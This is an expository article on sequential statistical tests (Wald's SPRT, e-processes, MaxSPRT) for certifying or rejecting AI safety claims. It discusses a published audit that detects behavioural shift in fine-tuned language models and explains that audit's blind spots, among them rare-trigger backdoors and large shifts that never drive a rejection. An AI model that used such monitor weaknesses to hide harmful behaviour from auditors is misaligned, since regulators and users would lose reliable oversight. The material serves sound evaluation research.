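# Sequential statistical testing for certifying or rejecting claims that an AI system is safe

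## Safety claims as statistical hypotheses

A sequential test is a statistical test in which the investigator examines results as they arrive and may stop as soon as they settle the question. The method came out of munitions inspection in the Second World War. A British inspector might take 30 fuses from a large batch and fail the batch if too many were defective. Armitage (2013) recalls in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* that he and other wartime statisticians improved on this by having inspectors test a small sample first, pass or fail the batch at once if the answer was clear, and test more fuses only in doubtful cases. Abraham Wald generalised the theory, and from the 1950s medical researchers used it to decide when to end a clinical trial.

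Before a company releases an AI model, evaluators run it through test cases, count the harmful outcomes and report whether the count supports a release. Each case takes time and money, so evaluators would like to stop early. However, many modern sequential tests allow them to stop early only if they find that the system is unsafe, and have no rule for concluding that it is safe.

### Trials, scoring rules and the harm rate

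"The model is safe" is too vague for data to contradict. To test it, an evaluator has to specify what counts as one attempt, what counts as harm and how much harm is tolerable. For the claim that a chatbot will not write working malware, a *trial* might be one request, drawn at random from a stated collection, together with the chatbot's reply. The *scoring rule* might count a reply as harmful if it contains malicious code that a security expert can get to run. The *harm rate*, written p, is the probability that a trial produces a harmful reply. Evaluators cannot observe p directly, so they infer what they can about it from a count, such as 3 harmful replies in 200 trials.

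Kaur (2026) stresses in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the harm rate p depends on the whole test setup, not just the model. A stricter judge who also flags borderline replies raises p even if the model is unchanged. What counts as a trial matters just as much. If an expert sends a chatbot a hundred probes, basing each one on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the probes are neither independent nor alike.

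Kaur takes an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts (1.2%) had drawn a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the relevant rate for users.

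The *tolerated rate*, p0, is the harm rate at or above which a system counts as unsafe. It is a policy choice that test data cannot determine. One rude reply in a hundred may be acceptable, but one usable recipe for a pathogen in a hundred is not. The choice can also change a test's verdict. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, set a tolerance of 0.20 in advance for false admissions by the evaluator. The study found none among 20 components, calculated with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 0.139, and declared safety confirmed. With a tolerance of 0.10, the same result would not have been enough.

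### Two errors that exchange names

A *null hypothesis* is the starting assumption of a test, kept unless the data contradict it. Despite the name, it need not be a claim of zero effect. *Statistical significance and its critics* (Mayo and Hand, 2022) mentions a Covid-19 vaccine trial whose null hypothesis was that efficacy did not exceed 30%. In a safety evaluation, the evaluator has to choose whether the null hypothesis is "safe" (p is below p0) or "unsafe" (p is at or above p0).

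The tester then measures how badly the data fit the null by computing a *p-value* (unrelated to the harm rate p), which is the probability of a result at least as far out of line with the null as the observed one if the null were true. If the p-value is at or below a threshold called the *significance level*, usually 5%, the tester rejects the null. The significance level thus caps the probability of rejecting a true null. *Power* is the probability of rejecting the null when a specified alternative is true.

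An evaluation can go wrong by declaring a safe system unsafe, which is a *false alarm*, or by declaring an unsafe system safe, which is a *false certification*. Textbooks use other names. They call the rejection of a true null a Type I error and the failure to reject a false one a Type II error, with the awkward result that the names change places when the null does:

| | Null: "safe" | Null: "unsafe" |
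|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Type I | Type II |
| False certification | Type II | Type I |

So a report that puts its Type I error below 5% tells the reader very little until the reader knows the null. If the null was "safe", the 5% protects the developer against a wrongful accusation. If the null was "unsafe", it protects the public. (The Type II entries also take for granted that somebody treats a failure to reject as a verdict, a habit that causes trouble of its own.)

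Radiation regulators faced this ambiguity long ago. EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), part of the American manual for surveying radioactive sites, lists the decision errors in separate tables for "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". The agency's Science Advisory Board explains in EPA (2025) that the null hypothesis in Scenario B is that the site meets the release criteria, or is "safe", while in Scenario A it is that the site does not meet them.

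### Why a clean sheet does not establish "safe"

Suppose an evaluator tolerates a harm rate of 1%, takes "safe" as the null, and runs 50 independent trials. How many harmful outcomes should lead to rejection? A system with a harm rate of exactly 1% produces two or more in about 9% of such evaluations, which is over the 5% limit, and three or more in 1.4%. The evaluator must therefore wait for three. Now let the system really be unsafe, with a harm rate of 2%, twice what the policy allows. The probability that it gets through all 50 trials without a single harmful outcome is

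(1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.36.

More than a third of the time this unsafe system gives a clean sheet. It escapes rejection far more often than that, since one or two harmful outcomes do not trigger the rule either:

| True harm rate | Probability of no harm in 50 trials | Probability of rejecting "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the tolerated rate) | 61% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 36% | 8% |
| 5% | 8% | 46% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 89% |

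The last column gives the power of the test from the second row down. Against a harm rate of 2%, the power is 8%, so the test misses such a system about 92 times in 100. These figures assume independent trials, but evaluators often write many prompts from a few templates, and responses to similar prompts tend to have the same outcome. Kaur notes that this correlation makes a test with no harmful responses even more likely at the same harm rate.

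This also applies outside AI. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that conventional analysis with p-values can provide evidence against a null hypothesis but never for it. Jerzy Neyman, who built much of the theory of testing with Egon Pearson, treated "accept" as mere shorthand. Mayo and Hand quote him as preferring "no evidence against H is found" to "do not reject H".

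*E-valuator* (2025) describes a sequential test that monitors an AI agent while it works. The null hypothesis is that the agent's final output will be correct, and the procedure accepts it if the run ends without a rejection. This is a reasonable operating rule, because someone has to decide what to do with the output. But the procedure only guarantees a limit on false alarms, meaning correct runs flagged as faulty, and not on wrong outputs that go unflagged.

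A failure to reject can still carry information. For Mayo and Hand, a claim has evidence behind it when it has passed a test that would probably have exposed the flaw if the flaw were there. A system with a harm rate of 10% would fail the 50-trial test 89% of the time, so a pass is fair evidence that the harm rate is below 10%. It is almost no evidence that the rate is below 2%, and the policy required less than 1%. The evaluator can therefore defend only a weaker claim than the null hypothesis that the test failed to reject.

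The power of a test depends on the alternative hypothesis, so the same set of prompts can have low power for one purpose and high power for another. Kaur calculates power for AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another has a rate of 0.5%, the benchmark has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. Yet a model with a 1% harm rate has only a 0.5% chance of producing no harmful responses across all 520 prompts. Comparing two models is harder than bounding the harm rate of one, so a benchmark that can't reliably detect a difference between models may still put a useful limit on a single model's harm rate.

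### The price of looking more than once

More trials would increase a test's power, but evaluators have good reasons to want fewer. An expert may have to annotate each output by hand, and producing a single output can take a long run by an agent that calls on several others. Further testing may also delay a release. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that practitioners often use only 10 to 50 cases, and decide during testing which cases to add and when to stop.

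Evaluators may be tempted to run an ordinary significance test after each batch of results and stop once the result is significant. Clinical researchers did this for years. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) reports a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

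The trouble is that each look gives chance another opportunity. Even when the null is true, a running average wanders, and a tester who stops at the first significant result will catch it on one of its excursions. Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of the effect in 1969. Pocock gives the figures for a comparison of two equally good treatments, with a 5% test at equally spaced points:

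| Number of looks | Probability of at least one false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Five looks at the data as it accumulates raise the probability of rejecting a true null hypothesis to 14%, nearly three times the 5% that the tester believes it to be. Five tests on separate sets of data would raise it to 23%. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks. With unlimited looks, the probability approaches 100%.

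Pocock's table assumes normally distributed measurements, whereas a safety evaluation usually records a yes or no. Repeated testing raises the false rejection rate for yes/no outcomes too. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduces the 1969 results for such outcomes by simulation, testing after every observation a true null hypothesis that the probability of a yes is one half. The false rejection rate reaches about 17% by the 50th observation and 26% by the 150th.

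One way to correct for repeated looks at the data is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. For five planned looks, Pocock lowers the threshold from 5% to 1.58%, which brings the overall error rate back to 5%. He applies this to a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, as if its organisers had planned five analyses. By the fifth analysis, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The difference is significant at the 5% level under an ordinary test but not under the corrected one, and Pocock calls the apparent advantage "interesting but inconclusive". For ten looks, the threshold falls to about 1%. McPherson had already presented that figure to physicians in a two-page note in 1974, and Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount the note's history in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*.

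The correction has a condition that AI evaluators will find hard to meet: they must decide the number of looks in advance.

Checking results repeatedly as they accumulate produces more false alarms if the null hypothesis is "safe", and more false certifications if it is "unsafe". Suppose the tolerated harm rate is 10%, and an evaluator can certify a system under any of three rules: no harmful outcomes in 29 trials, at most one in 46, or at most two in 61. Used alone, each rule certifies a system with a harm rate of exactly 10% slightly less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who tries them in turn on the same growing record, and stops at the first success, certifies that system about 9% of the time.

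At any point in a sequential evaluation, the verdict can be "unsafe", "safe" or "not yet known". The wartime inspectors could reach either "safe" or "unsafe" early, and so can Wald's sequential test, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers for automated driving. At each check, the test continues, stops in favour of the null or stops in favour of the alternative. Other tests use an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against a null. Zhou and colleagues use these tests because their limit on false rejections holds however often the evaluator checks the results, but a single e-process does not allow an early stop in favour of its null. Anyone relying on a sequential test for a release decision therefore needs to know which verdicts it can reach with a guarantee, and when.

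## Tests that can stop only to reject

An e-process is easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who bets against the claim that a system is safe. Her odds would be fair if the system were only just safe. If it is safe, no betting strategy gives her an expected profit, so if she grows rich anyway, the safety claim is probably false. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues build a general theory of testing on this idea in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, using the gambler's wealth to measure evidence against the null hypothesis.

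### A bet against "safe"

This example again uses a tolerated harm rate of 1%, with "safe" as the null hypothesis. A system with a rate of exactly 1% counts as safe here, and it is the safe system that is hardest to tell from an unsafe one. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and suspects that the true rate is 5%. Before each trial, she stakes about 4% of her wealth on a harmful outcome at odds of 99 to 1, which are fair odds if the probability of harm is 1%.

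A harmful outcome then multiplies her wealth by 5, and a clean trial multiplies it by about 0.96. Each factor is the probability of the outcome at a harm rate of 5%, divided by its probability at a rate of 1%:

harmful: 0.05 / 0.01 = 5

clean: 0.95 / 0.99 ≈ 0.96

Her wealth at any point is therefore a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two rates explain the results so far. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor per trial is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.9596 = 1, so she neither gains nor loses on average. If the true rate is lower, the average factor is below 1. Her expected wealth therefore never exceeds her starting wealth of 1 for any safe system, which makes her wealth an e-process.

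The evaluator rejects "safe" as soon as her wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the significance level. At 5%, that means a wealth of 20. One harmful outcome cannot get her there, since it brings her to 5 at most. Two bring her to 25, less whatever she has lost on clean trials. It takes about 39 clean trials to cancel one harmful outcome, which gives the following deadlines:

| Harmful outcomes | Reject "safe" if they occur within |
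|---|---|
| 2 | 7 trials |
| 3 | 47 trials |
| 4 | 87 trials |
| 5 | 127 trials |

Exposing a system whose harm rate really is 5% takes about 87 trials on average. Wealth grows by multiplication, so it is simplest to track its logarithm, which rises by about 0.041 per trial on average. Dividing the logarithm of 20, about 3.0, by 0.041 gives roughly 73 trials. The true average is higher because this estimate assumes the wealth stops at exactly 20, but it usually jumps past.

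The fixed test of 50 trials described earlier, which also rejected on three harmful outcomes, caught a system with a 5% rate of harmful outcomes 46% of the time. The gambler's test catches the same system only slightly less often, in about 43% of evaluations by the 50th trial. It can also continue past 50 trials, and catches the system in 67% of evaluations by trial 87 and 80% by trial 127.

### Why constant checking does no damage

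The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. By this inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α.

Suppose the system is safe and the gambler quits as soon as she has 20. Let π be the probability that she ever reaches 20. Her wealth can never be negative, so her expected final wealth is at least 20 × π. But no rule for quitting can raise her expected wealth above 1 when the odds are fair or worse. So 20 × π is at most 1, and π is at most 5%.

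The test is anytime-valid because Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm at any point in an endless record. Repeated looks inflate the error rate of an ordinary significance test, but here an evaluator can look after every trial, pause, stop when she runs out of money, or add 200 trials because the result was close, and the limit still holds. In the example, the probability of a false alarm at a harm rate of exactly 1% is about 3%, which is below the limit, again because the wealth tends to jump past 20.

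The guarantee holds even if the gambler has a poor idea of the true harm rate. Her expected wealth is still at most 1 if the system is safe, but she will be slower to reject an unsafe one. *E-valuator*, the monitoring procedure for AI agents, uses a likelihood ratio because no other e-process has faster expected growth in the logarithm of wealth if the specified alternative is true. Evaluators can seldom be sure of specifying the right alternative, since they rarely know an unsafe system's harm rate in advance.

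If the gambler bets on a harm rate of 5% but the true rate is 2%, harmful outcomes are too rare to make up for the steady losses on clean trials. The gambler's wealth then tends to shrink, even though the system is twice as harmful as the policy allows. Wealth tends to grow only if the true rate is above about 2.5%. At a true rate of 2%, more than half of all evaluations would never reject, however long they ran.

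Averaging several e-processes solves this problem. The average is also an e-process, as Ramdas and colleagues point out, provided that the evaluator fixes the weights before seeing the results. The gambler can divide her initial wealth among bets on many rates, such as 1.5%, 2% and 3%. The money on the wrong rates dwindles, but a single bet that grows steadily will eventually carry the total past 20. If the bets cover all rates above 1%, the test will eventually reject any system with a harm rate above 1%.

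Rejection can take a long time. By the same rough calculation as before, even a gambler who knows that the true rate is 2% needs around 770 trials. At a true rate of 1.1%, she needs about 61,000.

### Tests that may never end

A *power-one test* is certain to reject the null eventually if the null is false. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed such tests in the 1960s. Wald's original scheme lets the investigator stop and accept the null, whereas with a power-one test, as Ramdas and colleagues put it, "we just keep going if we never reject".

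*A Best Sequential Test for Symmetry* (Burdick, 1973) defines a test "of Robbins type" as one that has a positive probability of never stopping if the null is true. This follows from the design, because such a test can end only by rejecting. If the null is true and the test rejects it at most 5% of the time, the test must run forever at least 95% of the time. An evaluator whose budget runs out before the test rejects must stop without a verdict.

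If a system has a harm rate of 0.5%, half the tolerated rate, the gambler's wealth typically falls to about 0.04 after 100 trials and below a trillionth after 1,000. Ville's inequality does not justify treating such low wealth as evidence of safety, because it limits only how often wealth rises when the null is true. To certify a system based on low wealth, an evaluator would need a limit on how often wealth falls when the null is false, and the definition of an e-process does not provide one.

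Ramdas and colleagues mention the trivial case of a quantity that starts at 1 and only decreases, which is a valid e-process for any null. For example, a gambler who throws away a tenth of her money at every trial has about half a percent of it left after 50 trials, whether the system is harmless or lethal. Her test will never produce a false alarm, but her losses are not evidence about the system.

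Sensible bets are not immune to this problem. In the example with the bet on 5%, a record of 100 clean trials leaves a wealth of 0.016. A record of 500 trials with ten harmful outcomes, evenly spread, leaves the same 0.016. The first record has no harm in it. The second has an observed harm rate of 2%, double what the policy tolerates. An evaluator who certified systems whenever wealth fell below 0.02 would treat these two records alike. (When wealth is a likelihood ratio between two exact rates, its reciprocal does measure evidence against the higher one, which is how Wald's test comes by its lower boundary. In this example, though, the higher rate is 5%, and evidence against 5% does not establish a rate below 1%.)

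Low wealth also delays rejection if the system becomes less safe later in a long test. Suppose that after those 1,000 trials a faulty update raises the harm rate from 0.5% to 5%. The gambler has to win back everything she lost before she can get from 1 to 20, and that takes about 870 further trials. A new gambler starting with a wealth of 1 would need about 73. An evaluator who expects the system to change should therefore plan from the start to place new bets, and allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

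### Detecting changes in a language model

In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of test to models that are modified after passing a thorough safety evaluation. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, can make a model more harmful even when the examples have nothing to do with harm. Repeating the full evaluation after each change is expensive, so developers and regulators would both benefit from a quick check that could reveal whether the model no longer behaves as it did when it passed.

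The test sends the same prompt to the original model and the current one. A scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. The null hypothesis is that the distributions of the two models' scores differ by at most a tolerance ε. If ε is zero, any difference between the distributions makes the null hypothesis false.

A small neural network, written φ, does the betting. After each batch of prompts it trains on the scores so far and learns which scores are typical of the original model and which of the current one. For the next prompt, if b is the original model's score and b′ the current model's, it multiplies wealth by

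(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε).

Wealth rises if the network can tell the models apart, because φ(b) then tends to exceed φ(b′). If the network has learned nothing useful, the two values are about equal on average and wealth does not grow. The values of φ lie strictly between −½ and ½, which keeps the factor positive.

Dividing by exp(ε) keeps the test valid when the policy permits a small change. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap, φ(b) − φ(b′), that any network of the permitted kind could find. If the null is true, that gap is at most ε, so the numerator averages at most 1 + ε. Since exp(ε) is never smaller than 1 + ε, the whole fraction averages at most 1, and the wealth is an e-process. Differences within the tolerance therefore don't increase the gambler's wealth on average. The network must also train only on earlier prompts, because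 a gambler who has seen the result before betting can always win.

The published algorithm draws a prompt, scores both replies, and updates the wealth. If the wealth has reached 1/α, it rejects the null and stops. Otherwise it trains the network again and draws another prompt, with no other condition for stopping.

In their first experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned versions of three openly available models (Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on harmful answers to destroy their safety training. This gave them ten corrupted versions of each model from successive stages of training. They compared each version with its original by giving both prompts that tend to elicit toxic text and scoring the replies with Perspective API, a public tool. Each comparison used up to 2,000 prompts, and they ran it 48 times with ε at zero and α at 5%. Even for the corrupted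 versions of Llama 3 closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs. It detected the change in more distant versions with fewer prompts. The results for Mistral and Gemma were similar.

To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the two sets of replies. They ran up to 4,000 prompts, 24 times per model, and also applied a standard test of whether two samples differ (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test) after every batch of 25:

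| Model | False alarms, betting test | False alarms, repeated standard test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.2% | 8.3% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma | 0% | 8.3% |

These percentages are imprecise because each comes from only 24 runs, where one false alarm is 4.2% and two are 8.3%. Even zero false alarms in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%, by the same reasoning that applies to a safety evaluation that finds no failures. The experiment is consistent with the 5% limit, but only the proof establishes it. With so few runs, the few results above 5% are not a concern. For example, one corrupted version of Llama 3, compared with itself, set off the test in two of 24 runs, or 8%.

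In a second experiment, which allowed for some change, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and turning code into text. All five versions became more toxic. The version that moved furthest from the original, trained on turning code into text, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, became more toxic than a version fine-tuned specifically to refuse less. With a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the distance that results from changing only the settings for generating text, the test detected all five versions in each of 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. Detection rightly became rarer as the tolerance approached a version's actual distance from the original.

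ε is also hard to set because it is a distance that only a neural network can measure, and the estimate depends on how much data the network has had. For the more heavily corrupted models, the estimates were still rising when the prompts ran out. A regulator can explain to the public what a harm rate of 1% means, but would find it much harder to explain a neural-network distance of 0.0038 or to defend that threshold against a developer who preferred 0.01.

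### What 4,000 prompts without an alarm can tell a regulator

Suppose a regulator certified a model last year and now tests whether the current version has changed by more than a set tolerance. If the test has not rejected after 4,000 prompts, the regulator still cannot conclude with 95% confidence that the change is within the tolerance. The test guarantees at most a 5% probability of rejecting a model that is within the tolerance, but it does not limit the probability of missing a larger change.

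The regulator can still draw on the experiments. The test detected each of the five fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 in all 24 runs, so its true detection rate for each is probably at least 88%. If the current model had shifted as much as those versions did, and in a similar way, the test would very likely have detected the change within 4,000 prompts. This conclusion rests on the test's measured power, not its formal guarantee, and applies only to similar prompts, the same scoring tool and a comparable model. For a different behaviour or a much larger model, the regulator would have to measure the power again.

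One of Richter and colleagues' own results shows how easily a failure to reject can be over-interpreted. They compared the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model, on translation. They set the tolerance at the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in its prompt. The test did not reject in any of ten runs of 600 prompts each. Richter and colleagues suggest that worked examples may affect larger models more strongly, or that Aya's smaller size may cancel out its multilingual training. Another possibility is that 600 prompts were too few. On a standard measure of translation quality, Aya's lead over plain Llama 3 (0.0435) was slightly larger than the gain from worked examples (0.0414). The test used a different measure, but these scores give no reason to think that the difference between the models was well below the tolerance.

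More prompts would not necessarily have settled the matter. Richter and colleagues' proof that the test will eventually reject a difference above ε assumes that the network's bets keep increasing wealth faster than the entry fee reduces it. That assumption can fail even when the difference is well above the tolerance. Suppose the original model gets a "yes" on a yes/no score 55% of the time and the current model 45%. If the network's outputs can range from −0.45 to 0.45, the distance between the models is 0.09. The best possible bet increases the logarithm of wealth by only 0.01 per prompt, because a gambler who stakes more loses too much in the bad rounds. With a tolerance of 0.05, the fee is five times the gain, so wealth shrinks indefinitely although the true distance is almost double the tolerance. The limit on false alarms still holds, but a regulator who assumes that a test of this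 kind would have found a difference by now is relying on a property the test may not have.

The method is also not designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as backdoors, as its designers acknowledge. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, there is a 67% probability that none of the regulator's 4,000 prompts does. Even if one does, a single catastrophic reply among thousands of normal ones would have little effect on the result, although a human reader might consider it decisive. The factor for a single prompt is always below 2, so it takes at least five successful bets to raise wealth from 1 to 20, and the network must first have seen enough examples to learn what to bet on.

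The null hypothesis here is that the model is unchanged, not that it is safe. If the certified model was already producing harmful replies that the original evaluation missed, an unchanged model will keep producing them without triggering an alarm. A rejection also need not mean that anything is wrong. With smaller models, the test distinguished Aya from Llama 3 in nearly every run after only 100 prompts because Aya translated better.

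### Where a reject-only test is the right tool

Health authorities have used tests like this for two decades to watch for vaccine side effects. Clinical trials are too small to reveal very rare reactions, so monitoring has to continue after the public starts receiving the vaccine. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink brings together the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health maintenance organisations. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, a review of the field, the Datalink began using frequently updated records to monitor vaccine safety in 2005. *Real-time vaccine safety surveillance for the early detection of adverse events* describes an early application, which monitored a new meningitis vaccine for adolescents using weekly data from eight health plans.

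The method is the *maximised sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT, which the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff and five colleagues described in a paper of 2011. Its null hypothesis is that the vaccine causes no extra cases of the condition under study. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, set out how it works. From the number of people vaccinated, and their age and sex, investigators calculate how many cases they would expect anyway. Call this number μ, and the number that actually occurs c. Whenever c is larger than μ, the test statistic is

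(μ − c) + c × ln(c/μ),

and otherwise it is zero. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between "the vaccine multiplies the risk by c/μ" and "the vaccine has no effect". Wald's test requires the investigator to specify one increased risk in advance, and its performance depends heavily on that choice. The MaxSPRT uses whichever increase fits the data best at the time, hence "maximised".

Choosing the alternative after seeing the data inflates the likelihood ratio, so the maximised ratio is not an e-process and 1/α is no longer a valid threshold. Investigators therefore calculate a different threshold, which requires them to fix the length of surveillance in advance, as a number of expected cases. If surveillance ends at 20 expected cases and α is 5%, the threshold for the log-likelihood ratio is 3.63, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 38 instead of 20. Seven cases when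 two were expected would give a statistic of 3.77 and raise a signal. Six would give 2.59, and surveillance would continue.

So the MaxSPRT has an upper boundary and a preset end, but no lower boundary. It cannot stop early to declare a vaccine safe. The preset end does improve on an endless test, because investigators can calculate the probability that a given increase in risk will raise a signal before then. These are Kulldorff and Silva's figures for a test that may signal from the first case onwards:

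| End of surveillance (expected cases) | Risk × 1.5 | Risk × 2 | Risk × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 45% | 88% |
| 20 | 45% | 92% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Kulldorff and Silva say that if surveillance reaches its preset end without a signal, the investigator rejects the alternative hypothesis. The table shows that the strength of the evidence for this rejection depends on the size of the increase in risk. At 20 expected cases, the absence of a signal is good evidence against a threefold risk and fairly good evidence against a doubling. More than half the time, though, surveillance would miss a vaccine that raised the risk by half. To rule out that smaller increase, investigators would have to plan a longer period of surveillance before starting.

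Kulldorff and Silva explain why the people who run these systems don't mind lacking an early "safe" verdict. In a clinical trial, every additional patient is expensive, so it is important to limit the total number. In surveillance, the records arrive whether or not anyone analyses them, and a few more months of monitoring costs little. The main concern is the delay before a signal, because many people outside the monitored group are receiving the same vaccine in the meantime. For a vaccine that doubles the risk, with surveillance planned to 20 expected cases, a signal comes on average at about 7 expected cases. Stopping early because the vaccine looked safe would save almost nothing and would give up the chance of detecting a problem later.

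Two other features of vaccine surveillance make "safe" a reasonable starting assumption. First, the vaccine has already passed clinical trials, which provide separate evidence for the null hypothesis. Second, a signal leads to further investigation before anyone withdraws the vaccine. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* used monthly MaxSPRT analyses and followed up each signal by testing whether it held under different assumptions. An AI developer that monitors a released model is in a similar position if the model was properly evaluated before release.

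Before a release, by contrast, each further trial is expensive and delays the release, and there may be no earlier evidence that the model is safe. A reject-only test lets the evaluator stop early if the model is unsafe. If the model is safe, she must run every planned trial, and at the end she has only failed to reject the claim that it is safe.

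## Tests with a second boundary for acceptance

A gambler who bets only against "safe" cannot certify a system even by losing nearly all her money, because nothing limits how often an unsafe system would cause the same loss. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presented the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which limits how often an unsafe system is certified. The evaluator names a safe harm rate and an unsafe one, and stops when the results favour one strongly enough over the other.

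### Two harm rates, two boundaries

Suppose the tolerated rate is again 1%. The evaluator uses 1% as the unsafe rate and chooses 0.5% as a rate she considers clearly safe. The null hypothesis is that the system is safe, represented by a rate of 0.5%. She accepts a 5% probability (α) of a false alarm if the true rate is 0.5%, and a 5% probability (β) of a false certification if it is 1%.

She keeps a running likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. After each trial she multiplies it by the probability of the outcome at 1%, divided by its probability at 0.5%:

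harmful: 0.01 / 0.005 = 2

clean: 0.99 / 0.995 ≈ 0.995

High values favour 1% and low values favour 0.5%. She continues as long as the ratio stays between two boundaries, for which Wald gave approximate formulas:

declare "unsafe" at (1 − β)/α = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

declare "safe" at β/(1 − α) = 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

Each clean trial lowers the logarithm of the ratio by 0.00504. The logarithm of 19 is 2.944, and 2.944 / 0.00504 is a little over 584, so a system with no harmful outcomes passes after 585 trials. Each harmful outcome doubles the ratio, which takes about 138 clean trials to undo.

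| Harmful outcomes | Declare "unsafe" if they occur within | Declare "safe" if there are no more by trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 585 |
| 1 | – | 724 |
| 2 | – | 862 |
| 5 | 108 trials | 1,278 |
| 10 | 801 trials | 1,971 |
| 20 | 2,187 trials | 3,357 |

On a graph of harmful outcomes against trials, the two boundaries are parallel straight lines. Reliability engineers have long used such charts. The American military handbook MIL-HDBK-781A contains sequential plans with an acceptance line and a rejection line, using operating hours in place of trials and failures in place of harmful outcomes. For a plan with a 10% chance of each error, in which good equipment runs twice as long between failures as bad equipment, Wald's formula gives the running time needed to pass. Equipment with no failures passes after about 4.4 times the bad equipment's average time between failures, and each failure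 adds about 1.4 times that average to the time required.

### How long the test takes

As with the gambler's test, the average length is roughly the size of the logarithm's average final value divided by the size of its average step. At a true harm rate of 0.5%, the logarithm falls by about 0.00155 per trial. It ends at −2.944 in 95% of evaluations and at +2.944 in the other 5%, which averages to −2.65. The average length is therefore 2.65 / 0.00155, or about 1,710 trials. The same calculation gives 1,360 trials at a rate of 1%.

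These figures are slightly too low because Wald's formulas ignore jumps past a boundary. Allowing for this overshoot lengthens the averages:

| True harm rate | Average trials, Wald's approximation | Average trials, allowing for overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,710 | 1,750 |
| 0.72% | 2,480 | 2,680 |
| 1% | 1,360 | 1,480 |

A fixed-length test with the same two error limits needs about 3,140 trials and certifies the system if at most 22 are harmful. The SPRT therefore saves, on average, slightly less than half of these trials if the harm rate is 0.5% and slightly more than half if it is 1%.

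Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that any other sequential test whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's needs at least as many trials on average, under either hypothesis (as stated in Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). The theorem applies to the tests' actual error probabilities, and Wald's formulas only approximately achieve the ones the evaluator asked for.

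Fischer and Ramdas point out that the approximate boundaries limit the sum of the two error rates to α + β, but one of them can still exceed its own limit. In the example, overshoot occurs almost entirely at the upper boundary, which lowers the false alarm rate to about 4% and leaves the false certification rate just above 5%. The excess is tiny, but it affects the error that matters more to the public. Software packages for the SPRT have used these boundaries without correction.

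### Why a low ratio can count as evidence

The lower boundary works because the reciprocal of this likelihood ratio is also the wealth of a gambler, one who bets against "unsafe". Her factors are the original ones turned upside down:

harmful: 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5

clean: 0.995 / 0.99 ≈ 1.00505

If the true harm rate is exactly 1%, her average factor is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1.00505 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, she loses money on average, because each harmful outcome halves her wealth. Her wealth is therefore an e-process against the hypothesis that the harm rate is 1% or more. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5% for any unsafe system. When her wealth reaches 20, the original ratio has fallen to 1/20.

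An evaluator who wants a strict guarantee on both error rates can set the boundaries at 1/α and β, which here are 20 and 1/20. Fischer and Ramdas call this Wald's conservative SPRT. A system with no harmful outcomes then needs only slightly more trials, 595 instead of 585.

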